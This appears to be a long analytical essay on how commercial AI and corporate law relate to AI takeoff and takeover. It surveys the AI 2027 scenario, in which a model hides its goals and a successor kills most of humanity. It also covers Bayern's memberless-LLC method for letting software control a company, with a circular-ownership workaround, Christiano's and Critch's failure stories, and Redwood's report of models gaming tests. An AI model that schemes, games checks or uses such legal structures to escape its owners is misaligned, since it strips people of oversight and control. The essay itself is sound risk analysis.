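Christiano guessed that large general-purpose AI models would bring in about $1 billion in 2023. According to its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly took in another $10 billion that quarter.

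Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it made up the majority. Its quarterly growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which would still be nearly a fivefold increase over a year.

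Corwin was right that there would be years in which AI made money, and the jobs it took were mostly the in-between kind Corwin had described. It is too early to judge Christiano's prediction that the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one. The two companies' sales came to about 108 billion dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of world output, and the world economy was nowhere near doubling in four years.

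Christiano still thought the revenue was evidence for a gradual rise. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI could be earning anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when the takeoff happens, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. This person gives only a one-in-three chance that revenue will pass $100 billion before a takeoff, because four of the six steps lie below that level. Someone who expects a gradual rise is nearly certain that revenue will get that far. Passing $100 billion without a takeoff should therefore triple the odds of a gradual rise. A person who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would now put it at one in seven.

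A critic objected that no believer in a fast takeoff had ever made that prediction, because the theory is about what happens once a certain kind of AI exists, not how well other software sells before then. The critic argued that everyone should have expected AI to earn at least a billion dollars, since translation alone was supposedly a 60-billion-dollar industry and bad machine translation had been popular with tourists since the 1990s. If the range starts at a billion instead of 10 million, the odds against a fast takeoff only double, and its chance falls to one in five. Christiano also conceded that the test could never favour a fast takeoff, because every year without a takeoff counts slightly against a sudden one until it happens.

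### Why trained models need customers

The older scenarios mostly pictured AI as a program that people would write. Yudkowsky told Corwin that he meant to use only algorithms he understood, and he saw no need for a large organisation. He feared that somebody else would hack together a careless version first. Corwin doubted that AI was a problem for "few people with no money", and the way the industry developed supports his view. His other guess, that AI would need no specialised hardware, was wrong.

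Today's language models get their abilities from training. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a huge set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers use these numbers to predict the next word in a large body of text, and adjust them slightly after each error. Models with more parameters and more training usually did better, so developers kept making them bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

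Hardly anyone would invest that much money in a program that was kept private until it could take over the world. A trained model can earn money while its developer works on the next one. Its users also find faults and uses that the developer missed, much as Hanson's community of tool users would. Todd describes the result as a flywheel, in which revenue pays for computing power, which is used to make better models that bring in more revenue.

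Training has also changed what self-improvement would involve. A hand-written AI might rewrite its own code overnight on the machine it already had, but a language model can't do much by reading through billions of its own parameters. It can help people train a successor, but that takes experiments, many chips and often months, and its owner has to agree to pay. This makes a takeoff within days look less likely than it did in 2004, although better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Yudkowsky's remark about the directors and their supercomputer also holds up fairly well, because AI companies now routinely spend an AI's earnings on hardware for a better one.

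### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

A hard takeoff could still follow a commercial period. Yudkowsky expected the dangerous system to come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, much as the Wright brothers built the first plane that flew, and not from adding parameters to GPT-3. If he is right, the AI industry's sales are a poor guide to what comes next, because the dangerous system would be a different kind of machine from the ones the industry sells.

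That separation is harder to maintain if the products help to invent their successors. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, complained that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's report drew on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said its own earlier research had shown that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

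Better evidence followed on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

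Christiano had told Yudkowsky in 2021 to look out for something like this. At some point AI would make AI research as a whole twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would together take one year. The intervals also halved in Yudkowsky's calculation about computer speed, which Hanson disputed in 1998.

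So even the leading defender of a gradual rise thought it could end abruptly. The finding covers only one company and one kind of task, which is less than he had in mind, and it can't show whether the intervals are getting shorter. In the UberTool arithmetic, the first round of improvements was large, but r is still unknown. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for AI to practise on. If research comes to depend mainly on choosing good questions, or on waiting for experiments to finish, progress could stay at double speed for years.

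Anthropic in 2026 resembled UberTool in using its best tools to build better ones. It was also becoming more secretive about them. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. Fewer leaks are one of the conditions Hanson listed that make it easier for one competitor to pull far ahead. Unlike UberTool, though, Anthropic sold its models to the public, bought its computing power from other firms and had rivals close behind. Yudkowsky's suspicion of any UberTool that talked about return on investment would also apply, because companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, talk about it a lot.

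### How *AI 2027* puts commerce before the takeover

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has both a commercial period and a fast takeoff. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, sells AI agents to businesses, and investors pay for ever larger data centres. OpenBrain uses its best models for its own research and sells cheaper versions later. In early 2026, its internal models make its progress on algorithms 50% faster. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 make that progress 50 times faster.

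Agent-4 hides goals of its own. The staff find signs of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and builds models that people can check more easily. In the other, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 for fear that a Chinese rival will catch up, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

Agent-5 then goes to work for the government and the public, and gives excellent advice. The economy grows so quickly that the government can be generous to people who lose their jobs, and most of them don't mind. The United States and China set up special economic zones, exempt from the usual bureaucratic rules, where robots build factories that make more robots. By 2030 the AIs can run industry without human help, and they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

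In the SL4 scenarios, a lone AI had to earn or steal whatever it needed to become independent. In *AI 2027*, investors and governments build the AI's industrial base because they want what the factories make. Through commerce, Agent-5 also gains a reputation for making good decisions, so people let it make more and more of them, which would be sensible if its goals were what they seemed.

The timetable is the easiest part of the scenario to doubt. It allows roughly two years to build much of a robot economy, while Ford's Willow Run plant, a wartime rush job, took about three years to go from groundbreaking to peak bomber production. Defenders can reply that Ford had no superhuman planners, and that existing car factories could switch to making robots. The scenario's predictions about AI research have held up better so far. METR's estimate of a doubling is fairly close to OpenBrain's figure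 at a similar stage of the story, although METR measured how fast the models improved and the story's figure covers only algorithms. As of December 2026, the dates the story gives for its most important events were still months away.

In the AI 2027 ending where people lose, nearly three years pass between the first signs that Agent-4 is disloyal and the attack. During that time the AIs mostly do what their customers ask, and do it well, so no one could tell from OpenBrain's sales whether its models were loyal.

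## The company as a legal body for AI

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does business under its developer's name, so the question of who owns its earnings doesn't arise. It would arise immediately for an AI acting on its own behalf. Software can't open a bank account, sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay, but a company can.

In *Re: how shall the singularity take off?*, posted to the Extropians list on 28 December, the British science fiction writer Charlie Stross (2001) described a company as a legal entity that owns property, obeys instructions and passes instructions on to companies it holds shares in, according to a charter that works like "pre-wired programming". He knew of companies that owned one another in a circle. A friend of his sold ready-made companies, and used "robot companies" as secretary and treasurer of each new one until someone bought it.

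Setting up a company in Britain cost about twenty pounds and still took a couple of paper forms. Stross asked whether any law would stop a company's constitution from defining a formal language and requiring the company to carry out any instructions its authorised directors sent as source code. He also suggested that a conscious AI should be software "running on and owned by" a limited company, because otherwise somebody might switch it off and say it was only a program.

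An ordinary company would give an AI little protection, since its shareholders could still order the AI to be shut down. But if every shareholder is another company in the circle of ownership, no person has the right to give that order. Since 2008, Britain has required every company to have at least one human director.

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) turned the idea into fiction. The hero, Manfred Macx, has more than 16,000 companies. Each has three directors and is a director of three others, and their rules are computer code, so an order given to one spreads to the rest. When a divorce lawyer calls to ask who runs one of them, Manfred answers that its president, secretary and chair are all companies, which also own its shares. He wants the network to work out what a whole economy should make, which Communist central planners failed to do.

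The novel also shows how people might fight back. Somebody automates lawsuits the way Manfred has automated companies, and a new suit arrives every sixteen seconds. Some accuse companies that have no employees of wrongful dismissal. The lawyer also gets a court order freezing Manfred's assets, "ridiculous shell companies notwithstanding". A judge can go straight to the person who benefits from a circle of companies, even though its owner may be hard to trace. If an AI had no such person behind it, the judge would have to go after the companies' own bank accounts.

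### Are companies already a kind of AI?

Stross ended his 2001 post by saying he wasn't sure he wanted to share the planet with Microsoft when it "wakes up". The idea here is that companies already behave like AIs with goals of their own, even if everybody who works for them is human. People often confuse this with the idea about charters and source code, which is that software can control a company. A bakery controlled entirely by a program would support the claim about software control, but it wouldn't be evidence that companies staffed by humans behave like AIs.

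Stross had made the second claim on the list that August, in an argument about whether multinational companies' interests conflict with humanity's. He wrote that corporations have "their own interests and agendas", and that an officer who puts personal preferences first can be fired or sued. He thought one could ask the same question about AIs more capable than people. Lee Corbin (2001), in *RE: The Myth of the Monstrous Machine*, found this interesting but didn't know whether the analogy would hold, because people usually assumed that AIs wouldn't have interests.

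The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) made the claim in an academic paper. He thought there was very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world, but that few people recognised corporations as artificial agents already living among us.

Stross returned to the subject in December 2017 in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an open goal, such as making electric cars, and a hidden goal of bringing in revenue. A company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. He compared this pursuit of revenue to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He also compared employees to the cells of a body, since a company can replace any of them, including the chief executive.

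Companies also change their surroundings so that money keeps coming in. Stross's example was the car industry, which needs roads, fuel and towns laid out for driving, and pays lobbyists to seek laws that favour cars. By 2017 he no longer believed in the singularity, which he compared to a religion, and he offered the slow AI as a better guide to the future. He also saw little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI was coming soon, a view that looks much weaker now that companies hand whole projects to AI agents.

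*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's reply to the analogy on Arbital, goes through the abilities that would make an AI dangerous and checks which of them companies have. Companies are far better than any individual at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 would have picked its strongest player and done hardly any better than that person.

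A company also thinks no faster than its staff, and seldom tries to improve how it thinks. The rivals, governments and customers around it are as clever as its own people. Its staff also have their own interests, so an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison. Yudkowsky accepts that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but even their staff would probably object to being made into paperclips.

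AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, similarly says that companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but that he reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any human group today.

Yudkowsky is right that companies can't outwit everyone else, but they can chase revenue for decades at other people's expense without doing so. His reply therefore leaves much of Stross's complaint unanswered. Most of the limits he lists also exist because companies consist of people. If software did the work, a company could think faster than its competitors, copy its best manager a thousand times, and have no employees who fear prison. So whether the law lets software control a company matters much more than whether Microsoft already counts as an AI.

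### Bayern's company with no members

Under American law, a computer program can't hire an agent or be one. It is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for what it does. The American law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out in 2014 that Bitcoin already let software control wealth without going through a bank or an owner. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argued that software could also use most private legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, without any change in the law.

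An ordinary corporation is poorly suited to be a legal body for an AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, and so does the model statute that many other states follow. Shareholders of a small corporation can agree to run it in some other way, but it still needs shareholders, and a sole shareholder could probably cancel the agreement. A partnership normally needs at least two partners.

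A limited liability company, or LLC, is much more flexible. Its owners are called members, and they can settle almost everything in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular program determines.
3. She transfers the program, and the computers it runs on, to the company.
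4. She withdraws, and the company carries on without members under the same agreement.

The second step relies on a common feature of contracts, which often depend on facts that no party controls. A mortgage, for example, can tie the monthly payment to a published interest rate without making the rate a legal person. Bayern argues that an agreement can give legal effect to any state of a program in the same way. If the program outputs an instruction to rent a warehouse, the agreement makes that the company's decision, and the company can employ people to carry it out.

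The fourth step is the doubtful one, because under the uniform act that Bayern analyses, an LLC must close down after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York leaves more to the operating agreement. Bayern imagines a New York company whose employees keep working as usual during a separate search for new members. He suspects that hardly anyone would object if a rich family used such a company to manage its estate. One permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

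A footnote describes a way around the 90-day limit. The founder sets up two LLCs with identical agreements, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90 days never start. Statutes for ordinary corporations often deny votes to shares held in a circle like this, but Bayern found no similar rule for LLCs. This is a two-company version of the circle Stross had described on the mailing list.

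### The case against companies without people

Bayern's argument depends on the wording of statutes, and a judge might decide that the drafters never meant the 90-day rule to be optional, or that two companies owning each other are really one company with no owner. Courts can dissolve an LLC, and so can a state if the company stops paying its fees. Courts also sometimes "pierce the veil", making the people behind a company pay its debts, usually because they have abused the company form.

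Most of these remedies depend on a person being involved. A court acts when someone asks it to, and a company without members has no owner to complain, though creditors and public officials still could. Piercing the corporate veil works only if there is someone behind the company to hold liable. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, explained in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that one legal person can own another, and that liability may or may not pass up to the owner. That depends partly on whether the companies kept up the proper formalities. In Bayern's pair of companies, liability passed up to the owner would only come back to the first company.

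In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is their greatest advantage over companies that people run. A company would also conceal the program controlling it, because American states generally didn't know who controlled the companies they registered and so couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. If a state did crack down, the companies might move somewhere more lenient.

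Criminals already hide behind shell companies, so some of this danger is old. But a gang can fall apart when one member testifies against the others, and it usually loses its purpose when its leaders die or go to prison. A program would have no accomplices to testify against it, and it could keep carrying out its founder's plan for as long as it could pay for computing. It might also be easier to stop, because investigators could persuade a data centre to switch it off without having to arrest anyone.

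### The A-corp

LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses, whereas *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should create companies for them to run. Salib and Goldstein also proposed property rights for AIs as a way to keep the peace.

The proposal begins with an invented story set in 2030. You let an AI assistant improve your slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheaper ones. Three months later, two FBI agents come to your door because your home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper models no longer exist, and the logs list an AI agent that nobody will take responsibility for.

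Arbel and his co-authors see two problems here. The first, which they call thin identity, is connecting each AI action to a human who may be responsible. The second, thick identity, is sorting AIs into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish the one that acted. They think holding people responsible isn't enough, because an owner often can't predict or watch everything an AI does. They point out that when an employee commits a murder, the law is meant to be able to punish the employee as well as the employer.

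Their answer is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and the manager could pass on limited powers to other AIs. A contract or payment made without the certificate would have no legal effect, so every valid act would be traceable to an owner.

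That provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would share control of the A-corp's assets only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. The survivors would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, and would obey the law if breaking it would leave them worse off.

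How much they could lose depends on how much they own. Suppose an A-corp has 1 million dollars and a 10% chance of being caught if it commits fraud. If it is caught, it loses the proceeds and everything else it has. The fraud pays on average if:

0.9 × proceeds > 0.1 × $1,000,000

So any fraud worth more than about 111,000 dollars is profitable, and an A-corp with only 10,000 dollars would profit from one worth 1,200. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes the same point about driverless cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car, which owns nothing, should pay for an accident. Chesterman worries that people would use such persons as "synthetic fronts". The law could require A-corps to hold minimum capital or insurance, and owners would still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

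The problem of whose goals the company serves is harder to fix. Arbel and his co-authors expect an A-corp's goals to usually match those of its top AI managers. Its owner could end up much like a small shareholder in a public company, with a claim on the profits but little idea what the managers are doing. If so, the A-corp would be an algorithmic entity with a human's name in the register. This would improve on Bayern's company more by giving people somebody to sue than by keeping humans in charge.

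In December 2026 the A-corp was still an academic proposal. Those who proposed it think too few companies would adopt it voluntarily, and want legal mandates. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) opposed AI personhood that November in *The Rights Monster*, calling it "both unjustified and disastrous". They recommend that natural persons keep control and that companies register their AI systems and make their decisions readable.

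### Laws that say AI is not a person

American legislators have mostly taken the opposite approach to Arbel and his co-authors. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), twelve states had considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI legal status or declare that it can't be conscious. Four of them, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, had passed such bills by September 2026. Idaho's law, the first, was as much about animals and the environment as about AI. Later sponsors often gave religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, told reporters that a donkey wouldn't become human by learning to speak.

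Tennessee's law, the newest, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, records a House vote of 93 to 2 and a final date of 28 April 2026. One reason the sponsors gave was that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

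The law doesn't deal with that case directly. LegiPlex, another bill tracker, notes that "person" in Tennessee still includes corporations. AI Frontiers points out that none of the four laws settles whether something that isn't a legal person may run a corporation, which is a legal person. A company that follows the robot's orders can own land in Tennessee, even though the robot has no rights there. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article, finds a similar gap in the reasoning behind such laws, since limiting personhood to genetic humans makes it hard to explain why companies have been persons for so long.

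Bayern's method would probably work under these laws too, because the company is the legal person and its agreement mentions the program's output only as a fact. A court wouldn't have to treat the program as a person, a member or a manager.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further, BeInCrypto reports, by barring an AI from serving as "any officer, director, or manager" and from holding property, and by making a human answer for any crime. A court could reasonably use such a law against a company run only by a program. But the bill had not passed, and Trau (2026) reported on 9 November in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI.

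Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma wasn't among the four states with a law in September. That month Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, announced a bill to ensure AI isn't considered a person. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. That provision addresses Chesterman's worry more directly than a definition does.

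### Does an AI need to be a person?

An AI can already do business without legal personhood. Chesterman notes that American law accepts contracts made by electronic agents and treats those contracts as the acts of whoever uses the software. An AI that trades shares for a fund or orders stock for a shop doesn't need legal rights, because the fund or shop has them. As the AI's results improve, its owner may give it more money to manage, which would increase its influence without any change in the law.

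In Roman law a slave was property and could own nothing, but a master could let a slave run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master. Some of these funds were large. Chesterman reports that some legal scholars have proposed a similar arrangement for AI.

A master could also take the fund back, and this power is the main thing personhood would change. An owner can replace an AI, sell the business or switch off the computers. Personhood might give the AI a right to object, and a company with no members would leave nobody with the right to do these things. A legal body of its own therefore matters most to an AI with aims its owner would reject, like the single AI with a secret plan, and much less in scenarios where no AI seeks power and owners don't want to switch anything off.

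Even for the AI with a secret plan, an inattentive human owner might be enough. Bayern remarks in another footnote that a robot could get a long way in the legal system with a passive person's consent, or merely without that person's objections. An LLC can have several human members and give none of them any power. Such an LLC is easier to arrange than a company without members, and much less likely to attract a judge's interest. In the terms of the older scenarios, its members would be proxies, possibly without ever knowing it.

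The assumption that AI would need legal personhood to gain power through the economy has therefore not held up. Laws that deny AI personhood close one route to power, and they would make it harder for an AI to keep control of a company if the owner wanted it back. They do little when the owner is content to leave the AI in charge. A rule that a human must control every company, as Hoel and Aguirre recommend, would do more to prevent this, but regulators would have to distinguish directors who exercise real control from those who merely sign, such as one who approves 10,000 contracts in an eight-hour day and has less than three seconds for each.

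## Automated companies that trade mainly with each other

A director who has three seconds for each contract is probably dealing with companies whose directors are just as rushed. If software makes the decisions on both sides, whole chains of suppliers and customers could do business without anyone reading the contracts. In the extreme case, a group of automated companies forms a closed production loop, in which they supply one another with everything they need and so don't depend on human workers or customers. These scenarios replace the single AI of the SL4 stories with a system of firms, most of which do roughly what somebody set them up to do.

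Tim Tyler took an early step in this direction in his essay *The Awakening Marketplace*, which asks what practical problem will produce the first superhuman intelligence. A search company or a secret government laboratory might build it, but Tyler wanted to draw attention to the stock market, where traders decide where to put the world's money and some of the traders are already programs. In his scenario, programs take over the easier trades first, and their share grows until a network of machines in many countries allocates most investment. Tyler expected plenty of funding for such programs, since James Simons had earned an estimated 2.8 billion dollars in 2007, essentially by using computers to play the market.

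Tyler worried mainly about giving a machine the goal of accumulating money. Money is an inaccurate measure of what people want, and such a machine might take over the World Bank and print dollars. The World Bank doesn't print dollars, but the same concern applies to a central bank. Tyler still preferred this route to a military AI, because a network spread over many countries seemed less likely to serve only a tiny minority. The companies that received the investment still had human staff and customers.

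### A steel company and a robot maker

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined companies without human staff or customers either. *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex partly inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

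The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, railways and factories, and its growth figures would look excellent, but nobody would benefit from it.

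Alexander imagined two companies to show how this might work. One makes mining robots out of steel and sells them for money or cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. They could keep supplying each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Whether the loop grows depends on how much steel a robot produces in its lifetime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and produces 20 tonnes before it wears out after five years:

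new robots per old robot = 20 ÷ 10 = 2

A hundred robots become 200 after five years and about 100,000 after fifty. If a robot produced only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink.

Now suppose each robot also needs a 1,000-dollar chip from a factory where people work. If steel sells for 500 dollars a tonne, the companies have to sell 2 tonnes to outsiders for every robot they build. Each old robot then pays for about 1.7 new ones (20 ÷ 12), so the loop still grows quickly. But even when the loop is nearly complete and very profitable, outsiders can shut it down if they stop buying steel or making chips, because the last robots would wear out within five years.

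Alexander doubted that such loops would form. The first companies must have sold things to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every company exists because of some person's demand. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. The same reasoning seems to apply to ownership. People funded the first company, and if it invests in others, people own those indirectly. Alexander called humans "the stockholders of last resort", but added "is this right?" in brackets.

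The main reply was that a loop could form by accident. Two pricing programs once reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was listed at more than 20 million dollars. But no goods had to change hands for that to happen, so it is weak evidence that a loop could form among companies trading physical goods such as steel and robots.

Alexander's better argument was that a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the nearest human customer, each serving the next slightly wrongly. If each layer kept 99% of the original purpose, 37% would be left after a hundred layers, and if each kept 95%, less than 1% would. Purposes can't really be measured in percentages, but small errors could add up this way. Alexander's example, which is hard to connect to any person's needs, was a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders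 could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.

The objection about demand is also weak, because a company that buys a robot is a customer too. Moravec expected unsold goods to fill the warehouses once nobody earned a wage, but around a quarter of world output already goes into buildings, machines and other investment. Owners currently invest because they expect to sell to people eventually, so companies selling to each other in a loop would need some other reason to keep investing.

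Ownership matters more. Alexander thought governments might give every citizen shares in the automated economy, and that this would be very good for a while. But regulating the companies would then be as hard as giving an AI the right goals, since a program told to maximise shareholder value, for example, has no instruction to keep the shareholders alive.

Alexander ended by doubting the whole scenario because he thought a laboratory would probably produce a superintelligence before anyone could build an economy around AI. Several years of AI commerce have since made his doubt less persuasive.

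### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how shareholders could also lose control without noticing, even while they keep their shares.

The part called "You get what you measure" argues that AI will get better at raising numbers faster than it gets better at achieving what the numbers are supposed to stand for. A machine can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't use the same method to help him work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. In its scenario, police forces bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, but when they try to use their wealth to change something, their advisers only convince them that they have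 succeeded.

People correct such failures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for them, and they hand the job to machines that also pursue easily measured goals. This part of the scenario does not require any AI to seek power.

The other part does need AIs that want power. Training tries out a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. An AI that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because it would need good scores to be used. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. At first they would be useful, making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly; an automated company might disappear with the money, for example. Then a war or a natural disaster might cause so many automated systems to fail together that people couldn't recover, and the systems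 that sought influence would no longer have a reason to behave well.

The two parts are hard to separate. The researcher Carl Shulman commented that Christiano's wording misled readers into picturing a takeover without robot armies. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AIs with bad goals would control the weapons as well as the factories. Christiano later agreed that the catastrophic versions of "You get what you measure" are a kind of power-seeking, since power-seeking is the main thing that would make the damage permanent. People can replace even a very harmful measure unless something stops them.

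There is now direct evidence for the part about measurement. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program or downplaying problems. This is weaker evidence for influence-seeking, because a model can cheat on a test without planning anything beyond it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano put less emphasis on scheming and said the most likely danger was a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

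### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought competition could make the damage permanent. He set out the idea in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which credits Alexander's "ascended economy" as a forerunner. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a later version of the story:

1. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job.
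2. Companies that automate work faster and charge less. Those that insist on human staff lose business, until almost every company has automated or closed. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country.
3. Automated companies increasingly choose one another as partners, because they can agree deals more quickly.
4. Companies in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing turn out to supply everything the others need. Critch calls this group the production web.
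5. The web keeps selling cheap goods to people but no longer needs them as customers. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down, and by then people depend on the companies too much to shut them off safely.

The preference for automated partners could become strong, and the pressure would be greatest on the last company that still employs someone to read contracts. Suppose a project needs twenty contracts, one after another, each with a different supplier. Each contract takes an hour if software acts for both sides, and five days if a person has to approve it. If all twenty suppliers use people, the contracts take 100 days, and automating one supplier saves only about 5% of that time. If only one supplier uses a person, they take nearly six days, and replacing that supplier cuts the time to 20 hours.

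Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up. In the fastest, which takes little more than a year, automated organisations give homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting one AI or closing one company would therefore have little effect, though an agreement to compete less fiercely might change a lot.

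Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate. The comparison is fair for the early stages, but a closed loop of automated companies would survive losing its human customers, whereas oil companies would collapse if drivers stopped buying petrol.

The last step depends on the companies' goals, because an AI that really worked for its shareholders would have no reason to let them run out of water. In *TASRA*, the software learned its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status.

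### Could the owners stop it?

In the discussion of Critch's 2021 post, Christiano objected that a company whose AI serves its shareholders can automate just as fast and trade with the same partners, and its shareholders collect the proceeds. He added that if things were going badly, an honest AI chief executive could explain this to the board.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI not to consult it. In his scenario, the AI at first meets the directors regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to stop consulting them, even though it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would resume meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach. Any board could rein in its own company,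 but the company would then lose business to the others.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they want is badly aligned, and that the remedy is better alignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost very little. If the average investor reinvests 99% of income and you reinvest 95%, your share of wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but feared that ruthless companies would pull ahead early, before anyone had negotiated limits. Shulman thought a handful of governments could negotiate those limits, since honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they too were about to die.

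Critch's answer works best for businesses where a delay of a few days matters. Waiting five days for approval is a serious handicap in share trading, but it hardly matters to a mine that takes years to open. The production web consists largely of mines, building firms and power companies, so their boards could keep meeting for a long time without much disadvantage. The pressure on them to stop would grow if robots could build a mine in a month.

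### Selection among AIs

Competition may also change the AIs themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Commercial AI meets all three conditions, because companies adapt their AIs to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers drop whatever works less well.

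Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's AI can do everything the other can, and it can also commit profitable crimes. Hendrycks expects AIs like this to do better and spread, along with AIs that deceive people and gather power, even if nobody designs them that way. He calls an AI "selfish" when its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends.

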